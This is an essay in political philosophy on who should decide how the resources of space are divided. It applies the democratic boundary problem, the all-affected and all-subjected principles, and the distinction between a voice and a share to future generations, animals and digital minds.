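# Who Should Decide How the Resources of Space Are Divided: The Democratic Boundary Problem and the Cosmic Endowment

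## The boundary problem, and the difference between a voice and a share

The democratic boundary problem is the question of who should take part in a decision if it is to count as democratic. A vote cannot settle this, because someone must first decide who can vote. Political theorists mostly discuss the problem in relation to states, secession and migration. It also arises in deciding how to divide the matter and energy of space, should a civilisation from Earth spread far beyond its own planet. The possible claimants include people now alive, people of the distant future, animals, and digital minds (emulated human brains or other AIs that run on computers).

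### A vote needs an electorate

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected the question of who makes up "the people". Frederick Whelan took up the question in a 1983 article, calling it the "boundary problem". If a group wants to settle its own membership by referendum, it must first settle who can vote in that referendum. Another referendum could decide this, but it would need an electorate of its own, and so on in an infinite regress. Whelan concluded that democracy cannot create the group that uses it, because a group must already exist before it can decide anything democratically. Dahl agreed that democratic ideas give no definite answer about who belongs to the people.

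Northern Ireland shows how people who all accept majority rule can still disagree about who should vote. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the British government acted for the citizens of Great Britain. As Gustaf Arrhenius recounts in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018), an old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, and an Irish nationalist would have called those boundaries a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, but another vote would not settle their dispute because they would disagree about who should take part in that one too.

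Arrhenius does not think the regress defeats democratic theory. He separates democracy as a decision method from democracy as an ideal of how power should be distributed. Nobody should expect the method to justify itself, because whatever ideal recommends voting, such as welfare or equality, can also recommend who votes. An ideal of fairly distributed power also bears on who should have some. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter in a volume on affected interests, goes further. It treats democracy as only one family of procedures, justified by serving values such as equality, peace and security, and holds that no single rule of membership suits every decision. On either view, the regress ends in a reason for including someone, and people can argue about that reason without first holding a vote.

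Theorists call the set of those entitled to take part the demos. The chapter lists three main accounts of who belongs to it:

- On the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
- On the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a decision binds or coerces should have a say in it.
- On the affinity principle, a say belongs to those who share a nationality, a society or a culture.

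Different principles for deciding who gets a vote can include quite different people. If a government permits a factory that pollutes the air of a neighbouring country, the permit affects people whom it does not bind and who share no nationality with the officials who issued it. The all-affected and all-subjected principles now have the most support, and both, read literally, would extend the vote far beyond the electorates of existing states.

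### What there is to divide

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because space is expanding. Sufficiently distant galaxies recede so fast that nothing leaving Earth today, not even light, would ever arrive. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the present limit at 16.5 billion light years. The sphere within that distance holds less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe, and the fraction is shrinking. (These figures assume that the expansion will go on accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.)

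*A Map of the Universe*, a 2003 astronomy preprint, puts the number of stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹. Spacecraft are slower, so this is an upper limit on the stars they could reach. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Cosmic endowment* puts the number within reach of probes at about 4 × 10²⁰. The difference hardly matters here. If ten billion people split the larger number equally, each would receive 200 billion stars, roughly as many as the Milky Way contains.

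Nobody has the authority to carry out such a split. Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos is space a private asset?* (2025), an opinion piece, finds that no global body has clear authority over space resources and that the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs is only an early form of one. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the international rules as sparse and out of date, and the allocation of property as an open question. Meanwhile, several states have begun to write property rules for their own companies, so national electorates are already deciding, in a small way, about resources outside every nation.

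The profile also describes a scenario in which delay would be harmful. Small self-replicating probes, all launched within a short period, might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and the people who launched them could find the result hard to undo. 80,000 Hours calls the case very speculative. If something like it happened, though, space might be divided in something close to a single decision, and a mistake about who took part would be harder to correct afterwards.

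### Constituency, domain and scope

Much of the literature treats the boundary problem as a question about voters only. David Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, thinks this is a mistake and distinguishes three variables. Constituency is who may take part in deciding. Domain is where, and to whom, the decisions apply. Scope is which matters the body may decide. Oxford City Council, in his example, decides about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services, and nobody need find that undemocratic. Tomer Perry, in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, works with nearly the same trio under the names membership, territory and jurisdiction. (Dahl's usage is a trap here, since he used "domain" for the persons who make up the unit.)

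A body that divides space might have a constituency made up of the governments of existing states, all living adults, or some much wider set that includes digital minds. Its domain could be the solar system alone or everything inside Ord's sphere. Its decisions could bind only the people who made them or also whoever later lives in the regions concerned.

Distance complicates the domain in a way it does not in Oxford. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, according to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). A central authority that relied on punishing violations afterwards would be nearly useless. So a body could divide regions where it could not enforce the division.

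The scope of the decision is just as unsettled. Besides how to allocate property, 80,000 Hours asks what constitutions settlements should have and what rules should cover instructions sent to automated spacecraft that have already left Earth. A body might decide who owns a star system but have no say over how the system's inhabitants govern themselves.

Miller's ideal is a body of people who decide matters that are properly theirs, for an area that they alone inhabit. When the constituency, domain and scope do not match, changing any one of them may help. Suppose a planned division would weigh heavily on people not yet born. The planners could change the constituency by appointing someone to represent those people. They could also shrink the domain by dividing only the nearest star systems, or shrink the scope by granting leases for a century instead of permanent titles. Neither of these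 last two remedies requires anyone to work out how unborn people would vote.

Miller wants members of a demos to have equal influence, but he also argues that a single decision rarely allows this, because the majority usually gets its way and the minority gets nothing. Over a long series of decisions, each member can expect to be on the winning side fairly often, provided that the same majority does not win every time. A once-for-all division of the cosmic endowment would give the losers no later decision in which to win.

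### Voice and share

Deciding who belongs to the constituency does not determine whether its members get a voice, a share or both. A voice is a part in making the decision, through a vote, a representative or some other counted input. A share is a portion of the resources, or of the income from them, that the decision assigns to someone. People often confuse the two, perhaps because the members of a small partnership have both. But when a family's property is divided, the people who decide how to divide it may not be the ones who receive it.

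| | Receives a share | Receives no share |
|---|---|---|
| Has a voice | Adult siblings who inherit a house and agree among themselves how to split the proceeds | A trustee who decides how much each heir receives and inherits nothing |
| Has no voice | A child heir, for whom the trustee holds money | The tenant of the house, who must leave when the family sells it |

The cases of the trustee and the child show that someone can have a voice without a share, or the reverse. People with a voice can also end up without a share because they are outvoted. If ten people divide a fund by majority vote, six of them can take all of it and leave the other four with nothing, even though those four had a full voice in the decision.

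The tenant may have more at stake than any of the siblings, but has neither a voice nor a share. Miller makes the same point with job applicants and with the employees of firms that bid for a government contract. An appointment can change an applicant's life, yet nobody would put the applicants on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee judge them fairly. This third kind of claim, to consideration, is weaker than a voice, because the people deciding may consider someone's interests and still decide against them, and that person has no vote. *Who Should Decide?* draws a similar line between who makes a decision, how they should make it (whose interests they should weigh, for instance) and what the right outcome would be.

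There is also a theoretical reason to keep voice and share apart. Perry distinguishes political justice, which concerns the power people have over one another, from distributive justice. If a dictator divided the stars equally, the distribution might satisfy an egalitarian, but everyone would still be under the dictator's power. A fair vote, on the other hand, might give most of the stars to a few people.

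A voice and a share can still protect each other. Someone with a share and no voice depends on the continuing goodwill of those who decide, or on a third party who holds them to their word. The child heir has a court that can remove a dishonest trustee, but there may be no such court between galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post of January 2026, argues against the expectation that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies, because property rights will not survive the arrival of vastly more capable AI. *Dos Capital*, another online essay, raises the same doubt and includes a remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who likens a legal title, in the face of a superintelligence, to a claim written in crayon on an index card and waved at the sea. A vote would not obviously offer better protection against a superintelligence, but it does give some security against other members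 of the same political order, because people who can vote on the rules are harder to dominate. Miller adds that this protection is never complete.

A share of resources also helps protect a voice. Campaigning, travel and advice all cost money, and a voter whose livelihood depends on another person may not dare to vote against that person. For a digital mind the dependence could be total, since it needs hardware and energy to keep thinking. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post of July 2026, argues that the usable energy in a galaxy ultimately provides years of experience and capacity for thought for everyone, so unequal shares would mean unequal lifespans as well as unequal luxuries. A voter who will soon run out of energy therefore has little time left to vote.

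### A hundred star systems

In an invented case that combines these difficulties, ten adults, two children, three dogs and five digital minds must divide 100 star systems. About 1,000 people will be born later, and who they are depends on the division, because different allocations send different couples to different places, which leads to different children. Nobody can list these future people before the decision and ask what each would want.

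The regress starts as soon as we ask who should vote on whether the digital minds get a vote. Suppose six of the adults oppose giving them one and four favour it, while all five digital minds favour it. The proposal fails by six to four if only the adults vote on it, but passes by nine to six if the digital minds vote too, even though nobody has changed their opinion.

Adults and perhaps digital minds can speak for themselves. The children, the dogs and the unborn could have a voice only through a proxy, a person or office that speaks or votes on their behalf. Arrhenius treats representation by proxy as a separate boundary problem from Whelan's, which, as he restates it, concerns only people who are competent and able to take part. Dividing space raises both problems at once. The next table shows how much depends on the answers if every member counts once.

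| Members | Number | Equal share, in star systems | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Adults and children | 12 | 8.3 | 7 |
| The above and digital minds | 17 | 5.9 | 9 |
| The above and dogs | 20 | 5 | 11 |
| The above and future people | 1,020 | about 0.1 | 511 |

The adults can pass any motion by voting together when the group has 17 members, but not when it has 20. In the last row, the proxy for the unborn holds 1,000 votes and could outvote all the existing claimants combined. Giving that proxy fewer votes could prevent this, but future people would then no longer count equally with present ones. The same row doesn't have to apply to both columns. For example, the group could let the 15 adults and digital minds vote, reserve half the systems for people not yet born, and give the dogs no territory but a guaranteed income for their care.

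Any proposal for dividing space, and any existing institution that might serve as a model, has to answer four questions, whether or not its designers asked them:

1. Who is a member?
2. On what ground does someone become a member: because the decision affects them, because it binds them, because of a shared nationality or culture, or for some other reason?
3. How are members counted? One vote or one portion each is only the simplest rule, and it is an awkward one for minds that can copy themselves.
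4. What does membership bring: a voice, a share, or both?

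## A say for everyone affected, including people not yet born

A maxim in the Justinian Code, a compilation of Roman law, required that all approve what touches all. Robert Dahl gave the idea its modern form. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts that he called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but almost immediately began listing its oddities. For example, he wondered whether a Latin American friend was right to say, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because American politics had such large consequences for his country.

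Fung and Gray take an example from a novel by Neal Stephenson, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. The climate improves in some countries and becomes severe in others, and foreigners have no democratic way to stop him. If a company launched self-replicating probes from one country, people everywhere else would be in much the same position.

### Goodin's route to a universal electorate

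The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended the principle at length in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Most states base their electorates on a common territory or history. Goodin argues that this could be reasonable because neighbours and compatriots usually affect one another's interests. Territory and history then matter only as rough signs of whose interests interlock, so he thinks it would be better to base electorates on the interests themselves.

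In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he similarly argues that living close together once made people's dealings frequent, deep and hard to avoid, but that people on different continents now have such dealings too. He also prefers the test of whose interests are affected to the rival test of who must obey the law. According to anonymous reading notes posted online in 2021 about the 2007 article, one of his examples is a national fishing quota, which, like the permit for a polluting factory, affects foreigners whom it does not bind.

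"Affected" still needs a definition. Giving a vote to everyone a decision actually affects is the obvious choice, but it is circular, because the result determines who is affected and also depends on who votes. Suppose the group with 100 star systems plans to dismantle one for raw materials, either the system where Ana hopes to live or the one where Ben does. If the group picks Ana's, the decision affects her and not Ben, so only she should have voted. But she would have picked Ben's, and then only he should have voted. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) reconstructs this argument and adds that a causal reading of "affected" has trouble with decisions to do nothing, since on the usual accounts a non-event causes nothing.

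Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, mention another possibility, counting the people a decision would probably affect. This is still circular, because the probability that Ana loses her system depends on who votes. The group could agree to treat both options as equally likely, but it would then be counting everyone any option might affect.

Goodin takes that step openly. His version compares each option with the status quo and includes everyone whose position any of them would change, so Ana and Ben both vote. This removes the circularity for a fixed list of options. But somebody has to write the list, and the people who write it need an electorate too. As Lagerspetz points out, a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could always have gone to another. Almost anything might be on the agenda, so almost anyone has an interest in what goes on it. Goodin concludes that,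 ideally, nearly every person on Earth would have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. He grants that this is impractical and looks for arrangements that come close to it.

Lagerspetz accepts the reasoning and thinks it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries, since ideally there would be none. The principle also does not identify a second-best electorate. If the whole world cannot vote on something, a country is not necessarily closer to the ideal than a town. Tännsjö goes further in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007), arguing that including only some of the affected may bias the decision in their favour, so it might be better to include none of them. In the case of the 100 star systems, 1,000 of the 1,020 claimants do not exist yet, so enlarging the electorate from ten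 to twenty might be no fairer to them.

A universal electorate is less strange for dividing the cosmic endowment than for rubbish collection, because any living person could receive any star and so everyone could be affected. Lagerspetz's objection is stronger for later decisions, such as whether one settlement may move its own asteroids.

Goodin does not worry about including too many people. He argues that if voters follow their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters also act on prejudice, mistakes and a wish to manage other people's lives. Even random votes could change the result in Lagerspetz's example, where a decision affects a thousand voters but not the other million. The gap between the million's yes and no votes would have a standard deviation of 1,000, so if the affected thousand split 600 to 400,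 their majority of 200 would still lose about four times in ten.

### Power in proportion to stakes

If each of the 1,020 claimants gets one vote, the ten adults hold about 1% of the votes on every question, including where they will live next year. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose a rule that would avoid this. They think a person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it, meaning the difference that the options make to how well her life goes. Strong feelings do not add to her stake. Someone with no stake gets no power, so the rule settles both who belongs to the demos and how much each member counts.

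They argue that existing practice already roughly follows this rule. Citizens have equal votes in general elections because their stakes are about equal, and towns run their own affairs because outsiders have little at stake there. In the limiting case of individual rights, a person alone decides what she thinks because no one else has a stake in it.

They also prove a small theorem about weighted voting. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that rises more and more slowly, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher total of f always wins, because the winning side's gains in f add up to more than the losing side's losses. Since the totals rank all the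 options, majorities cannot go round in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, as they can under ordinary majority rule.

Suppose six of the ten adults propose to take all 100 star systems, about 16.7 each, and the alternative is an equal split of 10 each. They win an ordinary vote by six to four. If each vote's weight equals the number of systems the voter would gain or lose, the vote is a tie at 40 to 40. If f is the square root, the four who would get nothing win by about 12.6 to 5.5.

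An obvious objection is that anyone who knew the stakes this precisely would already know the best decision and could skip the vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that a stake measures how much someone's interests are involved, but not which option they favour. We may know that a dam matters enormously to the people in a valley without knowing whether they want it. This answer works well for dams but less well for dividing up the stars, because nearly everyone would rather have more of them, so a vote would add little to what we already knew from the stakes.

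The next table applies the rule to the larger group, using invented stakes. It assumes for now that the same 1,000 people will be born whatever the group decides and that the 20 existing members have equal stakes.

| Decision | Stake of each existing member | Stake of each future person | Adults' share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any decision, with one vote each | not counted | not counted | 1% |
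| Who uses the nearest system for the next 20 years | 100 | 1 | 33% |
| Whether to use up all 100 systems within a century | 10 | 100 | 0.1% |

Weighting votes by stakes gives existing members control of decisions that mostly concern them, since together they hold two thirds of the votes on the nearest system, and takes away almost all their power when the decision is permanent. This seems right, but the stakes are difficult to measure. Goodin warns in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people who report their own stakes will exaggerate them. One alternative is to give everyone the same number of points each year to spread over the issues they care about. Goodin prefers to give each person one vote for representatives who handle a wide range of business, so that differences in stakes roughly balance out. He concedes that this may fail for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board,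 and a body that only divides space would be another example. Points wouldn't help if that body met only once, because everyone would spend all their points on the same question and so have equal votes again.

On Brighouse and Fleurbaey's account, judging people's stakes in a decision requires a theory of justice to determine what counts as an interest and how much priority the worst-off receive. This seems tolerable for most political decisions, but for the division of the cosmic endowment it means settling a large part of what people are owed before anyone votes on who gets what.

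### People whose existence depends on the decision

In the table, the same people are born whichever division is chosen, but different divisions would really lead to different children. Derek Parfit argued that if a community chose between two economic policies, then after three centuries nobody living there would have been born under the other policy. Suppose a greedy division leaves later people with exhausted stars and lives that are poor but worth living. A fairer division would not have made those people better off, because other people would have lived instead, so it is hard to say whom the greedy division harmed. This is known as the non-identity problem.

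Tännsjö uses the problem to defend the all-affected principle from an awkward objection. Everyone affected should take part, the objection runs, but our decisions affect future people, who cannot take part, so the principle demands the impossible. He denies that our political decisions affect them. People who will exist whichever way a major decision goes are very rare a few generations ahead, and he expects any such people to live in isolated places that the decision hardly touches. People who exist because of the decision owe it their lives, and people who might have existed are not there to be affected. When critics point to nuclear waste, which would surely be bad for whoever is around, he replies that each person living near it, if her life is worth living, has reason to be glad of the policy that led to her birth. The policy may still be wrong, but not because it wronged her. (He accepts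 that an individual can harm a distant descendant, for example by hiding a tin of poisoned food that somebody eats generations later.)

Tännsjö did not consider an exception that could arise in space. Suppose people have already settled a star 1,000 light years away, and a body on Earth votes to take away half their territory. News of the vote cannot arrive for 1,000 years, so everyone born there in the meantime would have been born whatever the result. Those alive when the order arrives are worse off because of it, and the vote therefore affects future people in the ordinary sense. The exception does not cover a first division made before anyone has left the solar system.

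The non-identity problem matters even more when votes are weighted by stakes, because the result depends on which philosophical account of harm is used. If people who owe their existence to a decision have no stake in it, only the 20 existing members count in the table's last row, and the adults' share of the votes rises from 0.1% to 50%. If existence itself counts as a benefit, each future person has a whole life at stake, and the adults' share may fall below 0.1%.

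Tännsjö explores the implications of the second account. Suppose one policy would produce ten billion very happy people, and another would produce eleven billion different people with lives barely worth living. A representative of whoever comes to exist will have satisfied constituents under either policy, and so can't help choose between them. If all the possible people have representatives with equal votes, the eleven billion win. Weighting votes by stakes reverses the result, unless the second population is much larger. If a very happy life is worth 100 and a life barely worth living is worth 1, slightly more than a trillion people with the latter outvote the ten billion. Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion. With some 10²¹ stars available to settle, the population could far exceed a trillion.

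Tännsjö, who accepts the repugnant conclusion, still thinks this treatment of representation is too fanciful. He thinks the living should look for the morally right answer instead of trying to add up future people's interests. He relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters are on average more likely than not to be right, larger groups are more likely to reach the right answer. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. But if voters are usually wrong, larger groups are more likely to reach the wrong answer. That is a serious worry here, because living people dividing the stars between themselves and posterity all gain from the same mistake.

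Lagerspetz has a simpler reason for placing future people outside the all-affected principle. He says that people who do not exist are not political agents, so they cannot have a right to take part, and he thinks Ludvig Beckman was mistaken to treat future generations as a question about the principle at all. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy*, doubt that the matter can be settled without first explaining why democracy is valuable. If it is valuable as free discussion among equals, adding people who cannot discuss anything does nothing for it. But there is good reason to include the interests of later generations if we have duties to them and democracy is valuable because it produces fair distributions. This second view seems more relevant to a body that divides space, since such a body exists to produce a distribution.

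### Proxies, a commissioner and a reserve

Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, and later Andrew Dobson, proposed reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of posterity. Tännsjö objects that posterity cannot hold these representatives responsible. Lagerspetz makes a similar point about authorisation, arguing that such representatives may improve decisions but the people they speak for have not taken part. A trustee for a young child also acts without the child's participation, but the child will grow up and may then sue the trustee.

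The proxy would also have to decide what to vote for. *Public deliberation and the inclusion of future generations* lists pluralism, along with non-identity, among the obstacles to representation. Future people will presumably disagree with each other, as present people do, and a single proxy who casts 1,000 votes on one side would misrepresent many of them and decide everything alone. Several proxies with different views would help a little. *Who Should Represent Future Generations* (Byskov and Hyams 2022) notes that some theorists want one set of representatives for every issue that affects later generations, but its own account covers only climate planning, and expertise in climate might not help much in deciding who owns galaxies.

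Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the votes of people who cannot vote to whoever is most likely to take proper account of their interests. For future generations, they choose the electorate as a whole. They think that designing institutions on the assumption that voters do not care about posterity would be insulting and might make voters care less. But if the ten adults are the electorate, each receives 100 extra votes. Together they then hold 1,010 of the 1,020 votes, or 99%, even though counting future people had reduced their share to 1%. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that most people have a genetic interest in future generations. That interest is in their own descendants, though, and an adult could serve it by claiming twenty star systems for her family.

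The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint, to act as a guardian of later generations' ability to meet their needs. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how well they consider the long term, and make recommendations, but has no vote or veto. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or decides on another course. In either case, it must publish its response.

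The best-known test came in 2019, when First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled a motorway relief road near Newport. A planning inspector had recommended the road, but the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed it. Drakeford cited both the road's cost and its environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's opposition contributed.

Such a commissioner gives future people consideration, the weaker claim that Miller allows to job applicants, but no voice and no share. The office avoids some of the trouble over identity, because the commissioner can ask whether later people will be able to meet their needs without knowing who they will be or whether they would have been better off under another policy. It probably works best where decisions recur and a body that ignores one recommendation must face the commissioner again. It would probably work less well with ten adults who divide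 all 100 systems in an afternoon, because they would have to publish their reasons only once.

Leaving part of the resources undivided does more for later people, because they can vote for themselves once they exist and nobody has to guess what they want. Some plans for space would release resources in instalments for this reason. But present people still choose the size of the reserve. The group's 20 existing members are unlikely to vote to set aside 98 systems and share only two, which is what they would have to do to match an equal division among all 1,020 claimants.

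The people who open the reserve could take everything and leave nothing for their own successors, so the reserve needs some protection against each generation that reaches it. It also loses value while it stays closed, because the expansion of space carries galaxies permanently out of reach and anyone who ignores the agreement may settle the reserved systems first. These losses are small for a reserve of a few nearby stars over a century, and much larger for distant galaxies that people might reach only by launching early.

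### The rejected suitors

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a counterexample. Four men propose to a woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Weighting each vote by the voter's stake would not necessarily protect her freedom to choose. If her stake is 10 and each suitor's is 4, a motion that she must marry one of the four passes by 16 votes to 10.

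Warren (2017) replies in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* that only interests in self-determination and self-development should count. The suitors' wish to marry the woman cannot override her interest in running her own life. He keeps this restriction in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, where he treats the principle as part of social justice. The reply gives the right result, but it relies mostly on her right to decide, which holds however deeply her decision affects the suitors. Goodin would reach the same result differently, since he thinks democratic authority should not extend into a private sphere, whoever is in the electorate.

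In Nozick's marriage case, the woman has a prior right to decide. No claimant has such a right over unowned galaxies before they are divided, so the case does not refute the idea that everyone affected should have a say in the first division. It becomes relevant once people hold shares. If Ana owns a star system and refuses to let Ben live there with her, he may be badly upset, but he has no vote on her decision.

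Andreas Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raise a deeper difficulty in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021). Anyone who accepts the principle needs to explain why being affected by a decision should entitle a person to take part in it. They find three explanations in the literature (interest protection, self-government and welfare) and argue that all three fail. They then suggest two of their own, equal relations and fairness, which they also find deficient. They conclude that we should withhold belief in the principle or keep looking for a reason that nobody has yet identified.

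The division of the star systems gives some reason to doubt each of the five, whatever one makes of them elsewhere:

- One vote among 1,020 protects an interest poorly, and an enforceable minimum share would protect it better.
- A member with that one vote hardly governs herself.
- Adding voters increases welfare only if they vote well, which nobody can assume.
- Equal relations matter most among people who deal with one another, and the living will never meet most of their successors.
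- Fairness might be satisfied by a lottery for the stars, in which nobody votes.

In *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, Miklosi (2012) makes the related complaint that people who argue for global democracy do not specify what is supposed to be wrong with being affected.

The principle may still have a modest use, which Fung and Gray describe as a tripwire. When a decision damages someone's important interests and she has no influence over it, we have reason to investigate, and we may find that the real fault is a violated right or an unjust distribution. Used this way, the principle would give us reason to investigate a division of space that left out most of humanity, but it would not determine how many votes anyone should have.

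### A share in place of a vote

Goodin's fallback, according to the reading notes on his 2007 article, was compensation. Since a worldwide vote on everything is impossible, international law could require those who decide to compensate those whose interests they affect. This is a familiar remedy for a polluting factory, and it doesn't require everyone to vote on the factory.

Compensation needs a baseline, though, because a court must ask how the victim would have fared otherwise. Nobody owns a distant star today, so if ten adults take all 100 systems, everyone else is as well off as before. If the baseline is the status quo, they are owed nothing. People born later would also be owed nothing, because the court would be comparing their lives with never having existed. The baseline could instead be what each person was entitled to receive, but that amounts to saying they already had a share.

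An assigned share avoids both comparisons. A rule that reserves one system for every ten people who come to exist can benefit people whom nobody can identify in advance, without requiring any of them to prove that the division harmed her. The share may also give people a way to leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the freedom to leave can replace a voice only in large, anonymous groups, and only where the decision need not reflect people's interests in complicated ways. Dividing energy and raw materials comes fairly close to meeting the second condition, since one person's portion can be much like another's, but choosing a constitution for a settlement does not come close.

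Suppose the adults give each digital mind five systems but no vote. A digital mind may have little reason to complain about not having a vote if the adults then leave those systems alone. But if they keep making laws for those systems, it has a different complaint, because the laws bind it.

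## A say for everyone bound by the decision

A digital mind that has to obey the ten adults' laws could object to them even if they never made it worse off. The all-subjected principle supports this objection because it gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces, whether or not it harms them. Binding and coercion are different tests for who gets a say, but neither requires a measure of stakes or a baseline for compensation.

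On the legal reading, a person is subject to a decision if the body that makes it claims authority over her and tells her what she must or must not do. On the coercion reading, she is subject to it if someone uses force to carry it out against her, or is ready to. The two usually coincide within a state, since the government that makes the law against theft also pays the police. Over long distances, there can be legal authority without coercion. A body on Earth could pass laws for a settlement 1,000 light years away, and the settlers might feel obliged to obey, but the body could not force them to. Coercion can also occur without law, as when a fence restrains a dog, which has no legal duties.

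Either reading can include far more people than those who live under a law from day to day. Laura Valentini points out in *Who Should Decide?* that US law forbids her to steal on US territory wherever she is. An order to keep out of a star system would likewise apply to everyone.

### Foreigners and border guards

The best-known argument from coercion concerns immigration. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that a democratic state owes foreigners a part in deciding its border controls. His reasons are that such a state must justify its coercive power to everyone subject to it, by letting them take part as free and equal people in making the rules, and that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens.

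The first premise rests on the value of autonomy. Abizadeh takes three conditions of an autonomous life from the philosopher Joseph Raz: the mental capacity to form and pursue projects, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion may leave the first two intact, but he argues that it always violates the third. He imagines a slave whose enlightened master gives her plenty of good options. She has no wish to leave, but she would face corporal punishment if she tried, so she is not independent.

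To defend the second premise, he has to show that border controls coerce even people who never go near the border. He does this by separating being subject to coercion from actually being coerced. If P threatens Q with physical force, the threat subjects Q to coercion when it meets four conditions:

1. P tells Q that he will bring about some outcome X if she does A.
2. Q believes that doing A and suffering X would be worse than avoiding both, so X gives her a reason not to do A.
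3. P makes the threat because he believes it gives her that reason.
4. Q believes that P can bring about X and will do so if she does A.

A person subject to a coercive threat is actually coerced only if she refrains from the forbidden act partly to avoid the threatened outcome. Someone who has never wanted to kill anybody is therefore subject to coercion by the law against murder, even though the law has not changed what she does. Abizadeh says the same of Zambians who have never thought of moving to the United States. A state can also subject people to coercion without threatening them, by authorising its agents to use force.

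Abizadeh uses this argument to answer Whelan's regress. He thinks the regress arises because theorists assume that a bounded people must exist before any exercise of power can be legitimate. He drops that assumption and treats the demos as unbounded in principle, so even the existence of separate states must be justified to everyone. His demos resembles Goodin's universal electorate, but he does not want simple majority votes of the world's population. He would give the weakest participation rights to foreigners for whom entry has little value, stronger rights to those who need entry to have an adequate range of options, and perhaps the strongest to citizens. A global body could also delegate control of a border to the state concerned.

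### Prevention and reach

David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that preventing someone from doing one thing need not undermine her autonomy. Nguyen (2014), in *The Debate of Immigration*, sets out Miller's examples. A mugger coerces his victim because he forces her to do a specific thing, hand over her money. A householder who keeps out an obnoxious neighbour rules out one action and leaves the neighbour free to do anything else. The householder needs a justification but does not have to give the neighbour a say in the decision. Miller thinks the same holds for most would-be immigrants, provided they still have an adequate range of options elsewhere.

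He develops the point in *Justice in Immigration*, where he says that a state does not claim authority over someone who applies to enter from abroad. She must follow its immigration rules while she is applying, but she can escape even those by withdrawing her application.

Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answers that the law against murder also rules out one action and leaves the rest open. If preventive laws need no democratic justification, then much of the criminal law and of property law needs none either, and he doubts that a democrat can accept this. He also revises one of Miller's examples, in which Jane refuses to dine with Peter if he chooses a Thai restaurant. Jane does not coerce Peter, but she would if she threatened to kill him for going there, however many other restaurants he could choose. (Miller had himself criticised Friedrich Hayek in 1989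 for treating avoidable legal threats as though they did not coerce.)

Abizadeh seems right that preventive laws can coerce, but a more promising objection is that they do not coerce everyone. James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, observes that he cycles past a maximum-security prison in his town without being subject to its guards, and that this would change only if a court sentenced him or he set out to visit. Similarly, border laws reach some people abroad, such as visa applicants, but not a Zambian with no plans to travel. Even among the people a state coerces, James thinks it owes a vote only to those who fall under its power involuntarily and for an indefinite time, since a short-term visitor can consent to the rules and soon leave.

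### The owner of a star system

A title to a star system is at least an enforceable right to keep everyone else out. Miller's exchange with Abizadeh includes a close parallel, in which a landowner threatens to shoot, or have shot, anyone who sets foot on his remote Scottish island. Abizadeh thinks the threat subjects people to coercion even if they have no interest in the island. He argues that he is no more likely to develop an interest in murder than in landing there, yet the law against murder still needs a democratic justification.

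Suppose Ana owns one of the 100 systems and keeps it under guard, while Ben lives 1,000 light years away. On Abizadeh's view, Ben is subject to coercion and so has a claim to a say. But Abizadeh accepts that a householder can eject an intruder without consulting the intruder, because the law of trespass needs democratic justification but each use of it does not. By the same reasoning, Ben should have a say in the rules of ownership under which Ana got her title, but not in whom she invites to stay.

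Miller would probably deny Ben even that, since Ben has lost only one destination out of 100. But dividing all the systems at once is different from granting title to one. If six adults take all 100, the other four may be left without an adequate range of options, and Miller agrees that preventing them from using the systems would then need democratic justification. Whether their options are adequate depends on what they have at home. People with good lives on Earth may not need a star, but a digital mind that can get energy only from one of the 100 systems would be left without energy.

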